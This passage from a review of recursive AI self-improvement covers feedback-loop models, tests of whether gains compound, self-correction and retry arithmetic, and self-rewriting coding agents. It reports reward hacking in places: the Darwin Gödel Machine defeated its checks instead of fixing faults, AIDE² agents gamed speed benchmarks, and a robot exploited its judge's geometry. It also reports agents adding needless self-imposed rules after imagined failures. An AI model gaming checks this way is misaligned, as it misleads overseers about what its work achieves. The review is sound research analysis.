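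A part can also have little room to improve. If a kernel, like the one AlphaEvolve sped up, already uses 50% of what the chip can deliver, no AI can make it more than twice as fast. Other algorithms have improved by factors of thousands and may still have a long way to go. Large early gains in kernels are therefore poor evidence of how long the gains will last.

Inputs can limit each other in the same way when one can't replace another. Imagine a laboratory with enough chips to test 100 ideas a week. If its AI goes from proposing 100 good ideas a week to 1,000, the laboratory can pick better ones but can still test only 100. The core loop weakens unless the AI also finds ways to learn the same things from smaller experiments. Human judgement, data and the compute for running AI researchers could each become the scarce input instead. The scarcity of experimental compute is still an empirical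 question, which the section on measurement discusses.

Training compute may also limit gains, because some algorithms may help only at large scale. In an extreme case that the economists describe, capability equals training compute multiplied by either efficiency or compute, whichever is smaller. With compute at 10, raising efficiency from 1 to 10 takes capability from 10 to 100. Raising efficiency from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until the laboratory gets more compute. In this case, AI researchers could keep discovering better algorithms without visibly improving their models.

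### Narrow capabilities and money

So far "capabilities" has been a single number, but Cunningham and colleagues also split it into two kinds. *Narrow* capabilities are those that help improve algorithms, and only these feed the core loop. *Broad* capabilities are those that matter to the rest of the economy.

AI research could therefore accelerate without much progress in other fields. Suppose the two loops add up to 1.1, so efficiency accelerates, but each 1% rise in efficiency also makes broad capabilities 0.2% less responsive to further rises. For broad capabilities, the economists' condition becomes 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9, which is below 1, so their growth slows. This could happen if AI improves at coding and optimisation through automatic tests but lacks the data to improve at medicine or management. The economists acknowledge that dividing capabilities into two kinds is a simplification,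 because a system that is excellent at optimising algorithms might discover a way to learn everything else from less data.

More capable AI brings in more revenue, which buys the chips and data that make the next model more capable. This feedback loop doesn't need algorithmic progress, and it can push a system over the threshold when the software loops are too weak to do so alone.

To combine the loops, the economists first divide the core loop by one minus the direct loop. With the earlier figures of 0.25 and 0.6, that gives 0.25 ÷ 0.4 = 0.625, again below 1. Suppose a 1% rise in capabilities raises revenue by 0.5%, and a 1% rise in both training compute and data raises capabilities by 0.8%. The loop through revenue then adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, for a total of 1.025. Compute bought for experiments and for running AI researchers would add more. Because the total is above 1, progress accelerates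 without outside help, although the system now includes the company's customers and chip suppliers.

This loop is slow because factories and data centres take years to build. Investors currently fund much of AI companies' spending, so the loop also depends partly on how much investors expect AI to earn. Those expectations can rise or collapse much faster than companies can build data centres.

### Losses and delay

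An improvement in a model does nothing for research until it has passed through evaluation, training and deployment and reached the people or agents who do the next round of work. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds a model around this journey. He defines a reproduction number, by analogy with quantities such as the number of people each infected person goes on to infect:

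R = χa/σ

Here *a* is how strongly an improvement in AI could raise research productivity if nothing got in the way. The fraction of that effect that is realized is χ, which Burtsev calls *operational closure*, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. If R is above 1, a small improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle, but if R is below 1, its effects die away.

If a = 3, σ = 2 and half of the potential benefit survives, then R = 0.5 × 3 ÷ 2 = 0.75. If the laboratory gets better at checking and using what its AI produces, so that 80% survives, R rises to 1.2, even though the model itself is no more capable. High closure does not require removing people, since a laboratory with quick and competent reviewers may pass on more of the benefit than an autonomous system whose work keeps failing its tests.

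This is the same balance as in the economists' condition. Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, so R above 1, like E above 1, means that the percentage growth rate rises with capability. He also adds a delay between an improvement and its effect on research productivity. With R = 1.2 and a delay of six months, a small lead can grow by at most 20% per cycle, or 44% a year, however many researchers and chips the laboratory adds. Cutting the delay to three months would raise the annual limit to about 107%.

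In Burtsev's basic model, extra staff and compute speed up progress without changing R. A laboratory with plenty of both can therefore advance very quickly with R below 1, while one whose R has just risen above 1 may show no visible change. This makes R hard to infer from a chart of benchmark scores.

Feedback can also have a large effect when R is below 1. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, R never reaches 1, yet feedback brings a very high level of capability forward from year 96 to year 74. In another, R rises slightly above 1 and falls back as progress gets harder, but the system keeps the lead it has gained. Burtsev chose the feedback strengths to show different kinds of behaviour, so the dates aren't forecasts.

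The reproduction number, R, can also differ between a company and the industry. Suppose two laboratories each have an internal R of 0.8, and each picks up improvements from the other with a strength of 0.3. An improvement shared by both then reproduces with a strength of 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, so together the laboratories can sustain amplification that neither could sustain alone.

### What full automation does and does not imply

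In the Jones model, fully automating AI research does not by itself make progress take off. It changes labour, L, from a fixed number of people to the available compute multiplied by efficiency, A, because doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Ord makes this substitution, which changes the exponent on A from 1 − β to 1 + λ − β.

The exponent exceeds 1 only if λ is larger than β. If λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, the exponent is 1.2 and progress accelerates. If λ = 0.5 and β = 0.7, it is 0.8 and growth slows, even though the laboratory is just as automated.

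In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider acceleration a serious possibility. They estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas such companies employ thousands. But they list four frictions that slow progress: diminishing returns, limits on compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take time, such as training runs of three months or more. Full automation removes the third friction by definition, but the other three remain.

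A total below 1 shouldn't be too reassuring, because A can still grow enormously before the slowdown matters much. Suppose full automation makes research ten times faster overnight and the exponent is 0.8. A's growth rate starts at ten times its old level and then declines, but it doesn't return to that level until A has risen 100,000-fold.

Nor does acceleration have to wait for full automation, since the core loop can be strong enough while people still do essential work.

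### What an experiment has to show

Laboratories can't easily rerun their own history with weaker AI, but researchers can run smaller self-improving systems many times under controlled conditions. Chen, Zhu and Zheng separate five claims that such experiments might support, each of which needs its own comparison:

| Claim | Comparison needed |
|---|---|
| The final system is better | First and final versions, on tasks that played no part in choosing changes |
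| Gains build up | Every version kept, on the same set of such tasks |
| The process is repeatable | Two or more complete runs from the same start |
| The improver has got better | Earlier and later improvers, on the same starting system with the same budget |
| Gains compound | The comparison of improvers, repeated over several generations |

Authors don't always use "compound" in this sense. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) tests whether a method can improve an agent a second time, on a wider set of tasks, without undoing the first improvement. With the best method tested, the average pass rate was 76.4%, compared with 58.7% for the unimproved agent. This comparison concerns whether gains build up, which can happen even if the method is no better at improving agents in the second round than it was in the first.

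**Held-out tests.** The tasks used to choose which changes to keep can't also be used to show that the changes worked. Chen, Zhu and Zheng demonstrate this with an imaginary system whose proposals are all useless. The system scores each proposal with some random error and keeps any that beats the current best. After 99 proposals, it will on average have kept about four, and its score will have risen by about 2.5 times the typical size of the error, even though its expected gain on fresh tasks is zero.

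Systems also learn the quirks of their tests. One robot kept only changes that passed several checks, yet it failed its target task throughout 123 rounds. The program that judged whether the robot had reached an object drew an invisible sphere around the object, and the robot learned to stop on the sphere's surface. So held-out tasks should be scored by an independent judge. Fresh tasks won't expose the problem if the same AI grader, or one with the same biases, scores both sets of tasks.

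AIDE², the research agent from the previous section, shows how much several rounds and several runs add to a test. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues built it and let it propose 99 rewrites over eight days (*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, 2026). It kept seven, and its score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Two more runs kept two and four. A useless system would keep four on average, so these counts prove very little. The better evidence is that the final agent matched or beat, on four outside benchmarks, an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years.

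Even there, the gains didn't build up steadily. The agent from step 47 did better than the final one, from step 85, on two of the four benchmarks. The successful rewrites came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, with no apparent acceleration. There was no particular reason to expect any, because the human-designed agent proposed every rewrite in the run. The improved agents took over that job only in a separate test.

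A test of whether gains compound should give the earlier and later improvers equal budgets, because a later improver that gains twice as much with ten times the resources hasn't made the next gain easier. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines "positive recursive gain" as a successor's ability to make a comparable further improvement with less work than its producer, or a greater one with the same resources. The budget should cover failed attempts and evaluation. Allowing both improvers the same number of proposals isn't enough if one improver's proposals take five times the resources to run. It also helps to run plain search with the original system on the same budget, since many tries at a problem can produce a gain without any recursion.

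One test is to run the whole process twice, once with an improver that can change and once with the improver frozen at its first version. If the first run ends higher, letting the improver change was worthwhile. That result alone doesn't show that the later improver is better at improving a given system, because the two runs soon reach different systems, and some are easier to improve than others. Chen, Zhu and Zheng give the example of two systems that both score zero, where any improver would gain 0.1 on one and 0.8 on the other. If the old improver worked on the first system and the new one on the second, the new one would seem much better, even though both would do equally well on the same system.

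An ordinary curve of scores is hard to interpret for the same reason. Gains may shrink because the system is approaching the maximum score on its tests, even while the improver gets better. They may also grow because an unchanged improver has reached easier problems. Collecting more curves of the same kind doesn't show whether the improver has changed.

Researchers can test whether gains compound with a *swap test*, in which they give the frozen first improver and a later one identical copies of the same system to improve. Of 90 studies that described their own systems as recursive self-improvement, 26 claimed that the improver itself got better, and 23 of those reported some related comparison. Only four ran a swap test with equal budgets. An independent coder classified these comparisons, so this figure is more reliable than some others in the review, where an AI assistant did most of the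 first reading and tended to classify studies generously.

The AIDE² test that ended with nearly equal scores was a swap test, and it shows how expensive it is to run one properly. The discovered agent got close to its final score after about 20 steps, while the human-designed one took about 40. Each agent had three runs and scores varied a lot between them, so Srikanth and colleagues called the result inconclusive. They said that more runs would be prohibitively expensive.

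*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reports a clearer result, a 2.3-point advantage for the updated improver on one system and under one budget. Even a clear advantage doesn't establish that progress is speeding up. A swap test holds the starting system fixed, so it comes close to isolating the core loop, but acceleration depends on the total effect, including the growing difficulty of finding further improvements.

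A single swap test also covers only one step. To support a claim of compounding, researchers could save a frozen copy of the improver after each of several rounds, then give each version the same starting system, the same budget and several independent runs. Suppose the original improver gains 10 points on held-out tasks and the next three versions gain 12, 14.4 and 17.3. Each version's gain is then about 20% larger than the last. If the next three versions each gain 12 points instead, the process produced one better improver and then stopped compounding. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* sensibly recommends reporting the gains themselves as well as the differences between them. Otherwise, an improver that makes a system one point worse could look like progress over one that makes it three points worse, even though both harm performance.

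## Agents that iterate on a task

A swap test is useful only when the improver might have changed. In an agentic workflow the improver doesn't change, because the weights stay the same and nothing carries over to the next task. Iterating within a single task can still turn a poor first attempt into a good result, and in September 2026 an agentic workflow solved a famous open problem in mathematics this way.

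### Draft, check, revise, stop

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop in which a single model drafts, criticises and revises its own work. In one example, a user asks for a program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to N. The model's first draft adds them one at a time. The model then reads the draft, notes that this is slow and that a formula exists, and revises the program to calculate N(N+1)/2. It checks again, finds nothing to fix and stops. Each new prompt contains the earlier drafts and criticisms, so the model can avoid repeating mistakes. The loop ends when the model judges the work good enough or after a fixed number of rounds, which was at most four in the paper's experiments.

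Across seven tasks, the loop raised the scores of GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 by about 20 percentage points on average. The early rounds helped most. In one task, the model had to write a sentence containing up to 30 given concepts, and its average score rose from 29.0 to 40.3, 46.7 and then 49.7 over three rounds. Each gain was about half the one before. If that continued, the score would level off near 53.

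The loop barely improved results on school mathematics, where GPT-4's score rose from 92.9% to 93.1%. When ChatGPT reviewed its own solutions, its feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of the problems. The gain exceeded five points when an outside source identified the wrong answers, so the models could often fix mistakes that they couldn't find themselves.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) restarts a failed task instead of editing the draft. After each failure, the model writes a short note on what went wrong, and the scaffold puts up to three of these notes into the prompt for the next trial. *Reflexion* tested this on 134 simulated household tasks, such as chilling a tomato in the fridge. The agent with notes completed 130 of them within 12 trials, while an agent that restarted without notes stopped improving after six or seven.

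In Reflexion, the agent keeps its notes between trials of the same task but doesn't carry them over to other tasks. A note that the mug isn't in the cupboard doesn't help in a different kitchen. If the agent saved more general notes and loaded them for other tasks, that would be tool-building.

### Correcting mistakes without outside help

Some of Reflexion's other results depended on information that an agent wouldn't normally have. For example, when the agent answered questions about Wikipedia articles, a program checked each answer against the correct one to determine whether the agent should try again. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens without that information. Models answered a question, reviewed the answer for problems, and answered again, for up to two rounds. In one version the loop stopped as soon as the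 answer was correct, while in the other the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of common sense.

| Model and test | First answer | Loop stops when correct | Alone, one round | Alone, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
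| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |

With outside help, the model's score cannot fall, because the model never gets a chance to change a correct answer. On a multiple-choice test, the model can also try the options until one is right. Without this help, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three-quarters of the mathematics problems. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to make a correct answer wrong than to fix a wrong one.

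GPT-4 answered only 200 questions from each test, so its drop in mathematics amounts to 13 questions. But GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 also scored lower after review than with their first answers on both tests. The wording of the review prompt affected the size of the loss but did not produce a gain.

Huang and colleagues also found a flaw in the sentence-writing result from *Self-Refine*. The instructions for the first draft were less informative than those for the revision, so part of the gain came from the better instructions. When the model had full instructions from the start, its first draft scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

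Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) later found a clearer exception in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* They gave five newer models a second pass with no outside feedback. One test was Boolean satisfiability, in which the model has to choose true or false for each variable so that a logical formula comes out true. Finding such a choice can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the formula. The second pass removed about two-thirds of the errors on average. Mistral Large's accuracy rose from 35% to 65%, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong.

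Where answers were harder to check, the second pass introduced more new mistakes, in some cases about as many as it fixed. On multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75% of its answers and spoiled 13.25%. On expert-level questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10.6% and spoiled 9.3%, while DeepSeek V3.1 improved more, correcting 15% and spoiling 8.5%. Haiku also got worse at Codenames, a game of giving one-word clues, where it replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, so its check had almost no effect on whether it revised.

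Overall, the second pass helped more often than it hurt, a better result than in 2023. But Stav and colleagues compared it with a single first answer, which takes less computing power. They did not test whether using the same computing power to generate several independent answers and take a vote would have worked as well.

According to the survey by Chen and colleagues, developers responded to the earlier failures by basing criticism on something outside the model, such as running the code or looking up a source. Almost every new system the survey covers does this. The survey also cites a study of literary translation in which revision improved fluency, style and terminology more than faithfulness to the original. A reader who judged the drafts by how well they read could easily overestimate the improvement.

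### The arithmetic of retries

An agent can also discard a failed attempt and start from scratch. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success and the agent has a perfect checker, its chance of succeeding within n attempts is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 67% for 5 attempts, 89% for 10 and 99% for 20.

The first attempt adds 20 percentage points, the tenth adds 2.7 and the twentieth adds 0.3. In the previous section's notation, this series has r = 0.8 and a limit of 100%. On the next task, the first attempt again adds 20 percentage points.

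A less reliable checker lowers that limit. If the checker accepts every correct answer but also one wrong answer in ten, an attempt has a 20% chance of being correct and accepted, and an 8% chance (a tenth of 80%) of being wrong and accepted. So 8 of every 28 accepted answers are wrong, or about 29%, however many attempts the agent makes. If the agent stops at the first accepted answer, the results are:

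| Attempts allowed | Correct, perfect checker | Correct, imperfect checker | Wrong but accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 8% |
| 5 | 67% | 58% | 23% |
| 10 | 89% | 69% | 28% |
| 20 | 99% | 71% | 29% |

Extra attempts make the agent more likely to submit something, but they don't make an accepted answer more likely to be correct. Answers that pass the same checker are much less reliable on hard tasks. If each attempt has only a 2% chance of success, about 83% of accepted answers are wrong, because the checker has many more wrong answers to let through.

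Agents have a reason to stop early because real tasks vary in difficulty. They tend to finish the easy tasks in the first few attempts, so later attempts go to hard tasks, where an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this on short programming problems, using ordinary tests to decide which programs to accept and a much larger set of tests to find the mistakes they missed. With a penalty for accepting faulty code, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free. The paper also found that some weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o with any number of attempts, because too many of the programs that passed the ordinary tests were faulty.

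However, a better model's mistakes can be harder to catch. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found that tests of this kind passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, but 31% of those written by GPT-4o. A GPT-4o program that passes is still more likely to be right, because GPT-4o writes far fewer wrong programs. But a laboratory that upgrades its model needs to measure again how often its checker passes wrong programs.

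The formula also assumes that every task is equally hard, which makes retries look better than they are. If the model has a 40% success rate on half the tasks and can't solve the other half, the average is still 20%, but no number of attempts will solve more than half the tasks. In an example from Iyengar, Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, solves an average problem from a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time, which would imply 96% after ten attempts. The measured rates give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

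### Spending more compute on an answer

Retrying uses computing power on every task, whereas a developer can train a better model once and use it on all of them. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) helped establish when retrying is worthwhile in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*. They sorted competition mathematics problems into five levels of difficulty and chose how to use a fixed amount of compute at each level. Revising one answer repeatedly worked better on easier problems, where the first draft was usually on the right track. Harder problems could benefit more from independent attempts that tried different approaches.

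Choosing the method by difficulty gave the same accuracy as generating many answers and picking the best, with about a quarter of the compute. With the same total compute, a smaller model given extra attempts could beat one about 14 times its size on problems that the smaller model sometimes solved unaided. On the hardest problems, extra attempts helped very little, and using the compute for training worked better.

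These figures omit the 2,048 attempts that Snell and colleagues used for each problem to estimate its difficulty. They also had to train the model specifically to revise its answers and to judge individual steps, since prompting alone didn't work. Part of the workflow's improvement therefore came from earlier changes to the weights.

A method that uses less compute can take more time. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that one long attempt used less text than several short attempts followed by a vote, but that running the short attempts in parallel could reach the same accuracy up to 1.6 times faster.

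Iyengar (2026) focuses on the quality of the checker rather than the difficulty of the problem. His method uses a small set of tasks with known answers to estimate how often the models succeed and how often the checker is wrong, then uses those estimates to set how much to spend on attempts and on checking. On new tasks, it came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Every simple rule he tried, such as always using the strongest model, fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one case.

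One of his examples is agents that fix bugs in real software. When the agent made only one attempt, adding an AI checker that rejected doubtful fixes lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the checker rejected good fixes and there were no other attempts to replace them. A strict checker was worthwhile only when the agent made at least four attempts.

Using more checkers doesn't always help either. On one set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight AI judges. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of relying on one made almost no difference there. On difficult science questions, where the judges' mistakes were less alike, it raised the success rate by up to 4.8 points.

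### Teams of agents

Agents in a team can criticise each other, divide up the work or pass on useful results. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so their criticism of each other may not provide the outside feedback that a single model lacks. Huang and colleagues had three copies of a ChatGPT model debate their answers to school mathematics problems. After two rounds, which took nine responses, 83.0% of the final answers were correct, compared with 88.2% for a majority vote among nine separate responses.

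Different models can also have similar weaknesses. On the mathematics benchmark above, Llama-3-8B and Google's Gemma-7B mostly failed on the same problems. Iyengar calculates that sharing the attempts between them would have added about 5 points if their failures had been independent, but the actual gain was 1.6 points.

A much larger team, of about 10,000 agents, worked on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, if a suitable smooth force acts on the fluid. The agents found the proof in 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours putting it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit.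 According to Scientific American, he alleges that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of his related work, which OpenAI denies.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. According to the company, staff assigned some groups of agents to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents over from other problems and put this solution into their prompts. Later they used Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and share them, and the group that found the proof had received this help.

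The agents working on Navier–Stokes produced about 130 billion tokens, or pieces of text. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars". *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), by the programmer Simon Willison, calculates that all the text from the wider effort, including other problems, would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million. OpenAI used a stronger, unreleased model, so its actual costs may have been quite different.

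Finding the proof did not change the model's weights. The agents became more capable partway through because OpenAI switched them to a newer version of the model, not because they had improved themselves. OpenAI had started training the newer version on 28 August, four days before the effort began, and continued training it during the effort. If the company later trains a model on the agents' work, that will be a further step, and its effect will need to be measured separately.

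OpenAI reports no comparison with fewer agents or an older model, so it's unclear from this run how much the number of agents mattered. The result on the Euler problem, the version without viscosity, suggests that the new model could do a great deal with only 100 agents.

### What carries over to the next task

A plain retry loop isn't self-improvement as Ren and colleagues define it, because it makes no lasting changes. An agent with a 20% chance of success per attempt needs five attempts on average to complete a task, on the hundredth task as well as the first. If gains compounded across tasks, the agent would need fewer attempts on later tasks of equal difficulty.

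Work on one task can make the next easier if something carries over. OpenAI's staff did this by hand when they gave the Euler solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes. The solution may have made that closely related problem easier, but it wouldn't help the same agents repair a website. Agents can also save tools and notes for later use, and developers can train a model on its successful attempts. Both methods start with iteration, but the lasting gain comes from saving the tools and notes or training the model.

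One could object that this line is too narrow, because a team of agents that can solve Navier–Stokes might also discover a better way to train models, which would make its successor more capable. This is a real route to recursive self-improvement. Iteration could make it available sooner, because a laboratory can get useful research from a model whose individual attempts usually fail. If the discovery raised the success rate on similar research problems from 20% for the original model to 30% for its successor, the successor would need only about six attempts to match the original's chance of success with ten.

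But the discovery improves the successor only if the laboratory uses it in training, so this is retraining in which an agentic workflow supplies one of the inputs. Chen and colleagues similarly put AI research in a separate category because its gains build up "across systems, not within one".

Research on training methods is also harder to check than a mathematical proof. An experiment may use a lot of compute and still give a misleading result, especially if the method has to work at a much larger scale. If the checker were as unreliable as the one in the example above, 29% of accepted discoveries would be false, and running more agents would not reduce that share. The next discovery may also be harder to find. A successor that succeeds 30% of the time on the old problems might succeed only 20% of the time on the new ones, and so need as many attempts as before.

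## AI systems that write their own tools and scaffolding

An agent that saves tools and notes, or rewrites its own code, needs a rule for which changes to keep. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the strictest rule in 2003. His *Goedel Machines* describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite will be useful.

While it works, the Gödel machine searches for proofs that a change to its own program would be useful by its current measure of success. When it finds one, it makes the change and continues as the new program. Requiring proof also protects the machine's goals, because it can't switch to a measure that is easier to satisfy unless it proves that the switch is useful by its current one. The drawback is that it ignores any improvement that can't be proved useful, however large.

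Requiring proof that a change will help rules out almost every improvement to an agent built on a language model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that a tool that lets a coding agent run tests might help in the setting it was written for but confuse the agent elsewhere, depending on the model's training. Proving the tool's effect in advance would mean proving how billions of weights respond to a new prompt. It is much easier to run the agent on fifty tasks with and without the tool. Later systems therefore replaced the proof with a test, which is one level lower in the ranking of evaluators and doesn't guarantee that a change is an improvement.

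Agents can make changes at different levels. An agent can save a script, skill or note for later use without changing its own program. It can also rewrite that program, which is its scaffold. Or it can rewrite the procedure that produces the rewrites, so that the new procedure makes the next round of changes.

### Saved scripts, skills and notes

Voyager, a 2023 agent for the video game Minecraft, kept the programs it wrote in a library so that later programs could call them. A program for building a shelter can then collect wood by calling an earlier program in a single line. A skill library could therefore make later work easier without changing the model's weights, because the agent doesn't have to solve the smaller problem again.

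*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, lists coding agents' results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in Python projects. MemCoder, which refines a memory of a project's earlier code changes, raised its success rate from 68.4% to 77.8%. Live-SWE-agent, which writes new tools while it works, improved from 70.6% to 75.4%, but these tools are a lasting improvement only if the agent loads them in later tasks.

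In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) tested whether saved experience helps agents over a long series of tasks. They gave agents 105 software tasks, in seven chains of 15, and a separate series of 89 tasks at a computer terminal. They scored each task before the agent could learn from it. Their simplest method keeps one note of at most 2,048 tokens. After every four tasks, the model reads excerpts from tasks it failed and revises the note. The new note then goes into the prompt for later tasks, without a check on whether it is better than the old one.

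The note helped in all four combinations of two models and two series. Compared with an agent that learned nothing, accuracy rose by an average of 4.7 percentage points and token use rose by 3.6%. Each method went through each series only once, and the gain amounts to 18 more successes in 388 attempts, so its exact size is uncertain. ReasoningBank, a more elaborate method, extracts a strategy from every finished task and retrieves the relevant ones later. With either model, it solved fewer software tasks than the agent that learned nothing. One possible reason is that the note used the official pass-or-fail results, while ReasoningBank used a model's assessment of whether the task had gone well.

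Agents that keep changes across tasks can also keep mistakes. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* reports a study in which agents in 15 of 60 runs added lasting rules to their scaffolds in response to failures that had never happened. Unlike a bad draft, which is discarded when the task ends, a bad rule can interfere with every later task.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, or DGM, lets a coding agent rewrite its own code. The agent in its main experiment ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights stayed the same throughout. It began with just two tools: a command line, and an editor that could only show or replace a whole file. The system then went through 80 rounds of the following steps:

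1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A high score raises an agent's chance of selection and having many working children lowers it, but no agent's chance falls to zero.
2. The parent goes through the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes one feature to add.
3. The parent receives this proposal as an ordinary programming task and edits a copy of its own code. The edited copy is the child.
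4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. A child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the archive's top two attempts another 140.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. The system discards the others.

Keeping weaker agents helped. Two ancestors of the best final agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored below their parents. A version of the DGM that always built on the latest agent did worse, because one bad edit made later edits harder.

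The agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Many of the changes were ordinary engineering, such as letting the agent view part of a file, replace a single passage, and make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best one.

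The results on other benchmarks and with other models are stronger evidence. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a benchmark it had not evolved on, while the starting agent scored 14.2%. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also tested other models in both scaffolds. Switching from the original scaffold to the evolved one raised the share of SWE-bench tasks solved from 19.0% to 59.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 23.0% to 33.0% for OpenAI's o3-mini. Improvements to a scaffold can therefore remain useful after the model that wrote them is replaced.

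To test whether changing the improver mattered, the researchers ran a version in which the original agent wrote every edit. The edited agents improved at first, but the gains soon tapered off. This suggests the later agents were better at making edits. It isn't a swap test, though, because the two runs soon had different agents to improve.

The DGM also sometimes raised a score by defeating the check instead of fixing the fault that the check was there to detect.

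### What the rewrites contain

AIDE², which kept seven of 99 rewrites over eight days, applies the same idea to an agent that does AI research. An outer agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote an inner agent running on Gemini 3 Flash. The inner agent had a fixed dollar budget for each task, so a higher score had to come from spending the money better.

The original inner agent always built on its highest-scoring solution, and its prompts contained the full history of earlier attempts. The final version chooses among five styles of solution, such as conservative or aggressive, and every five steps it tries to improve the best solution in a different style. It also replaces the full history with a short summary, which made the typical prompt 7 to about 50 times shorter on four outside benchmarks. Shorter prompts cost less, so the same budget can cover more attempts.

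Some of the new code did nothing. One rule was supposed to stop the agent from choosing a solution that had scored well by luck, but Srikanth and colleagues replayed it on the outside benchmarks and found that it had never changed the choice. They don't know which parts of the final agent produce its gains. This could become a problem if a system keeps rewriting itself, because useless code will accumulate along with the useful code.

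The rewrites also reduced reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. The researchers asked the agents to speed up small programs for computer chips, then checked whether the programs were still faster when used to train a model. The original agent's reward-hacking rate was 55% over 38 cases, compared with 32% for the final agent and 39% for the agent that engineers had built by hand.

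The set-up may have encouraged this. The inner agent could see one set of scores, but the outer loop used a second, hidden set to decide which rewrites to keep, so tricks that worked only on the visible scores didn't make a rewrite more likely to be kept. But all the agents in this comparison came from one run, and the researchers couldn't trace the drop to particular rewrites.

### A high score and good descendants

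The DGM's design rests on the assumption that an agent that solves more programming tasks will also be better at editing its own code. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing agents' scores with the later success of their descendants. The measures that the DGM and a similar system, SICA, use to choose parent agents had correlations of only 0.27 to 0.44 with long-term improvement, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

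Their own system, HGM, scores an agent by the share of attempted tasks that it and all its descendants have passed. Suppose every agent attempts 60 tasks. Agent A passes 30 and its two children pass 20 and 22, for a combined rate of 72 out of 180, or 40%. Agent B passes only 24, but its two children pass 33 and 36, for a combined rate of 93 out of 180, or about 52%. HGM is therefore more likely to build on B, even though A passed more tasks itself.

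This measure had correlations of 0.63 and 0.78 with long-term improvement on the two benchmarks tested. HGM also found better agents than the DGM with less than half the processor time. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports a best result of 56.7% on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks. That figure isn't directly comparable with the original DGM's 50.0% because the two experiments used different models.

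If a self-rewriting agent's benchmark score rises from 20% to 50%, that is weak evidence that the agent has become better at improving itself.

### The cost of checking

Testing every edit on real tasks uses a lot of tokens. In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang counted all the tokens that agents used to improve themselves, including those for changes they later rejected. They studied three elaborate methods, two that rewrite the scaffold (Meta-Harness and RRSI) and one that builds a library of skills (EvoSkill). All three used more tokens on improving themselves than on doing the tasks, with both models and on both series of tasks. Checking changes took 75% to 94% of the tokens used for improvement. In one series, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens on retesting its old skills, compared with 182 million on the tasks themselves.

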